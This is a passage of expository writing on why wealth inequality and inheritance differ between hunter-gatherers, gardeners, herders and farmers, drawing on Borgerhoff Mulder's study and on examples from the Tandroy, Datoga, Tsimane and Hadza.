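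The ability to store and defend wealth matters too. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues note that some hunter-gatherers have large differences in wealth. These groups have rich fishing sites that last from year to year, and a family can guard a site and leave it to its children.

Customs can limit how much wealth parents pass on to their children. Cattle are easy to keep and to inherit, but the Tandroy of Madagascar hold lavish funeral feasts that redistribute the wealth of the richest families. Even if a Tandroy herder and a Datoga herder in Tanzania are equally fond of cattle, the Datoga herder's children may inherit far more of them.

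Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues tried to separate the effects of technology and institutions. They found that β was 0.21 higher among herders and farmers than among hunter-gatherers and gardeners. They attributed 45 per cent of this gap to technology, because herders and farmers depend more on material wealth, and the other 55 per cent to institutions, because the same broad kind of wealth passes to children more fully in some societies than in others. But this second part also reflects differences between the goods themselves. Material wealth meant household utensils among the Tsimane gardeners of Bolivia, while among the Datoga it meant livestock, which reproduce regardless of inheritance rules.

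Mobility, storage and sharing can therefore explain much of what looks like indifference to wealth, so we needn't assume that foragers are born less greedy than farmers. They can't explain all the differences between people. Wilira, for example, lived in the same camp as men who hunted while he slept. National differences in surveys, such as the gap between Chinese and Indonesian answers about an ideal fortune, are even harder to trace to one cause.

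Anthropologists doing fieldwork find it hardest to separate what people want from what their neighbours will let them keep. A Hadza man who wants ten knives and a man who never thinks about knives will probably each own just one. If the first man asked for more, others would demand them from him, so he may have learned not to ask. After enough years he may also stop wanting them, and an anthropologist who arrives then will find both men content with one knife.
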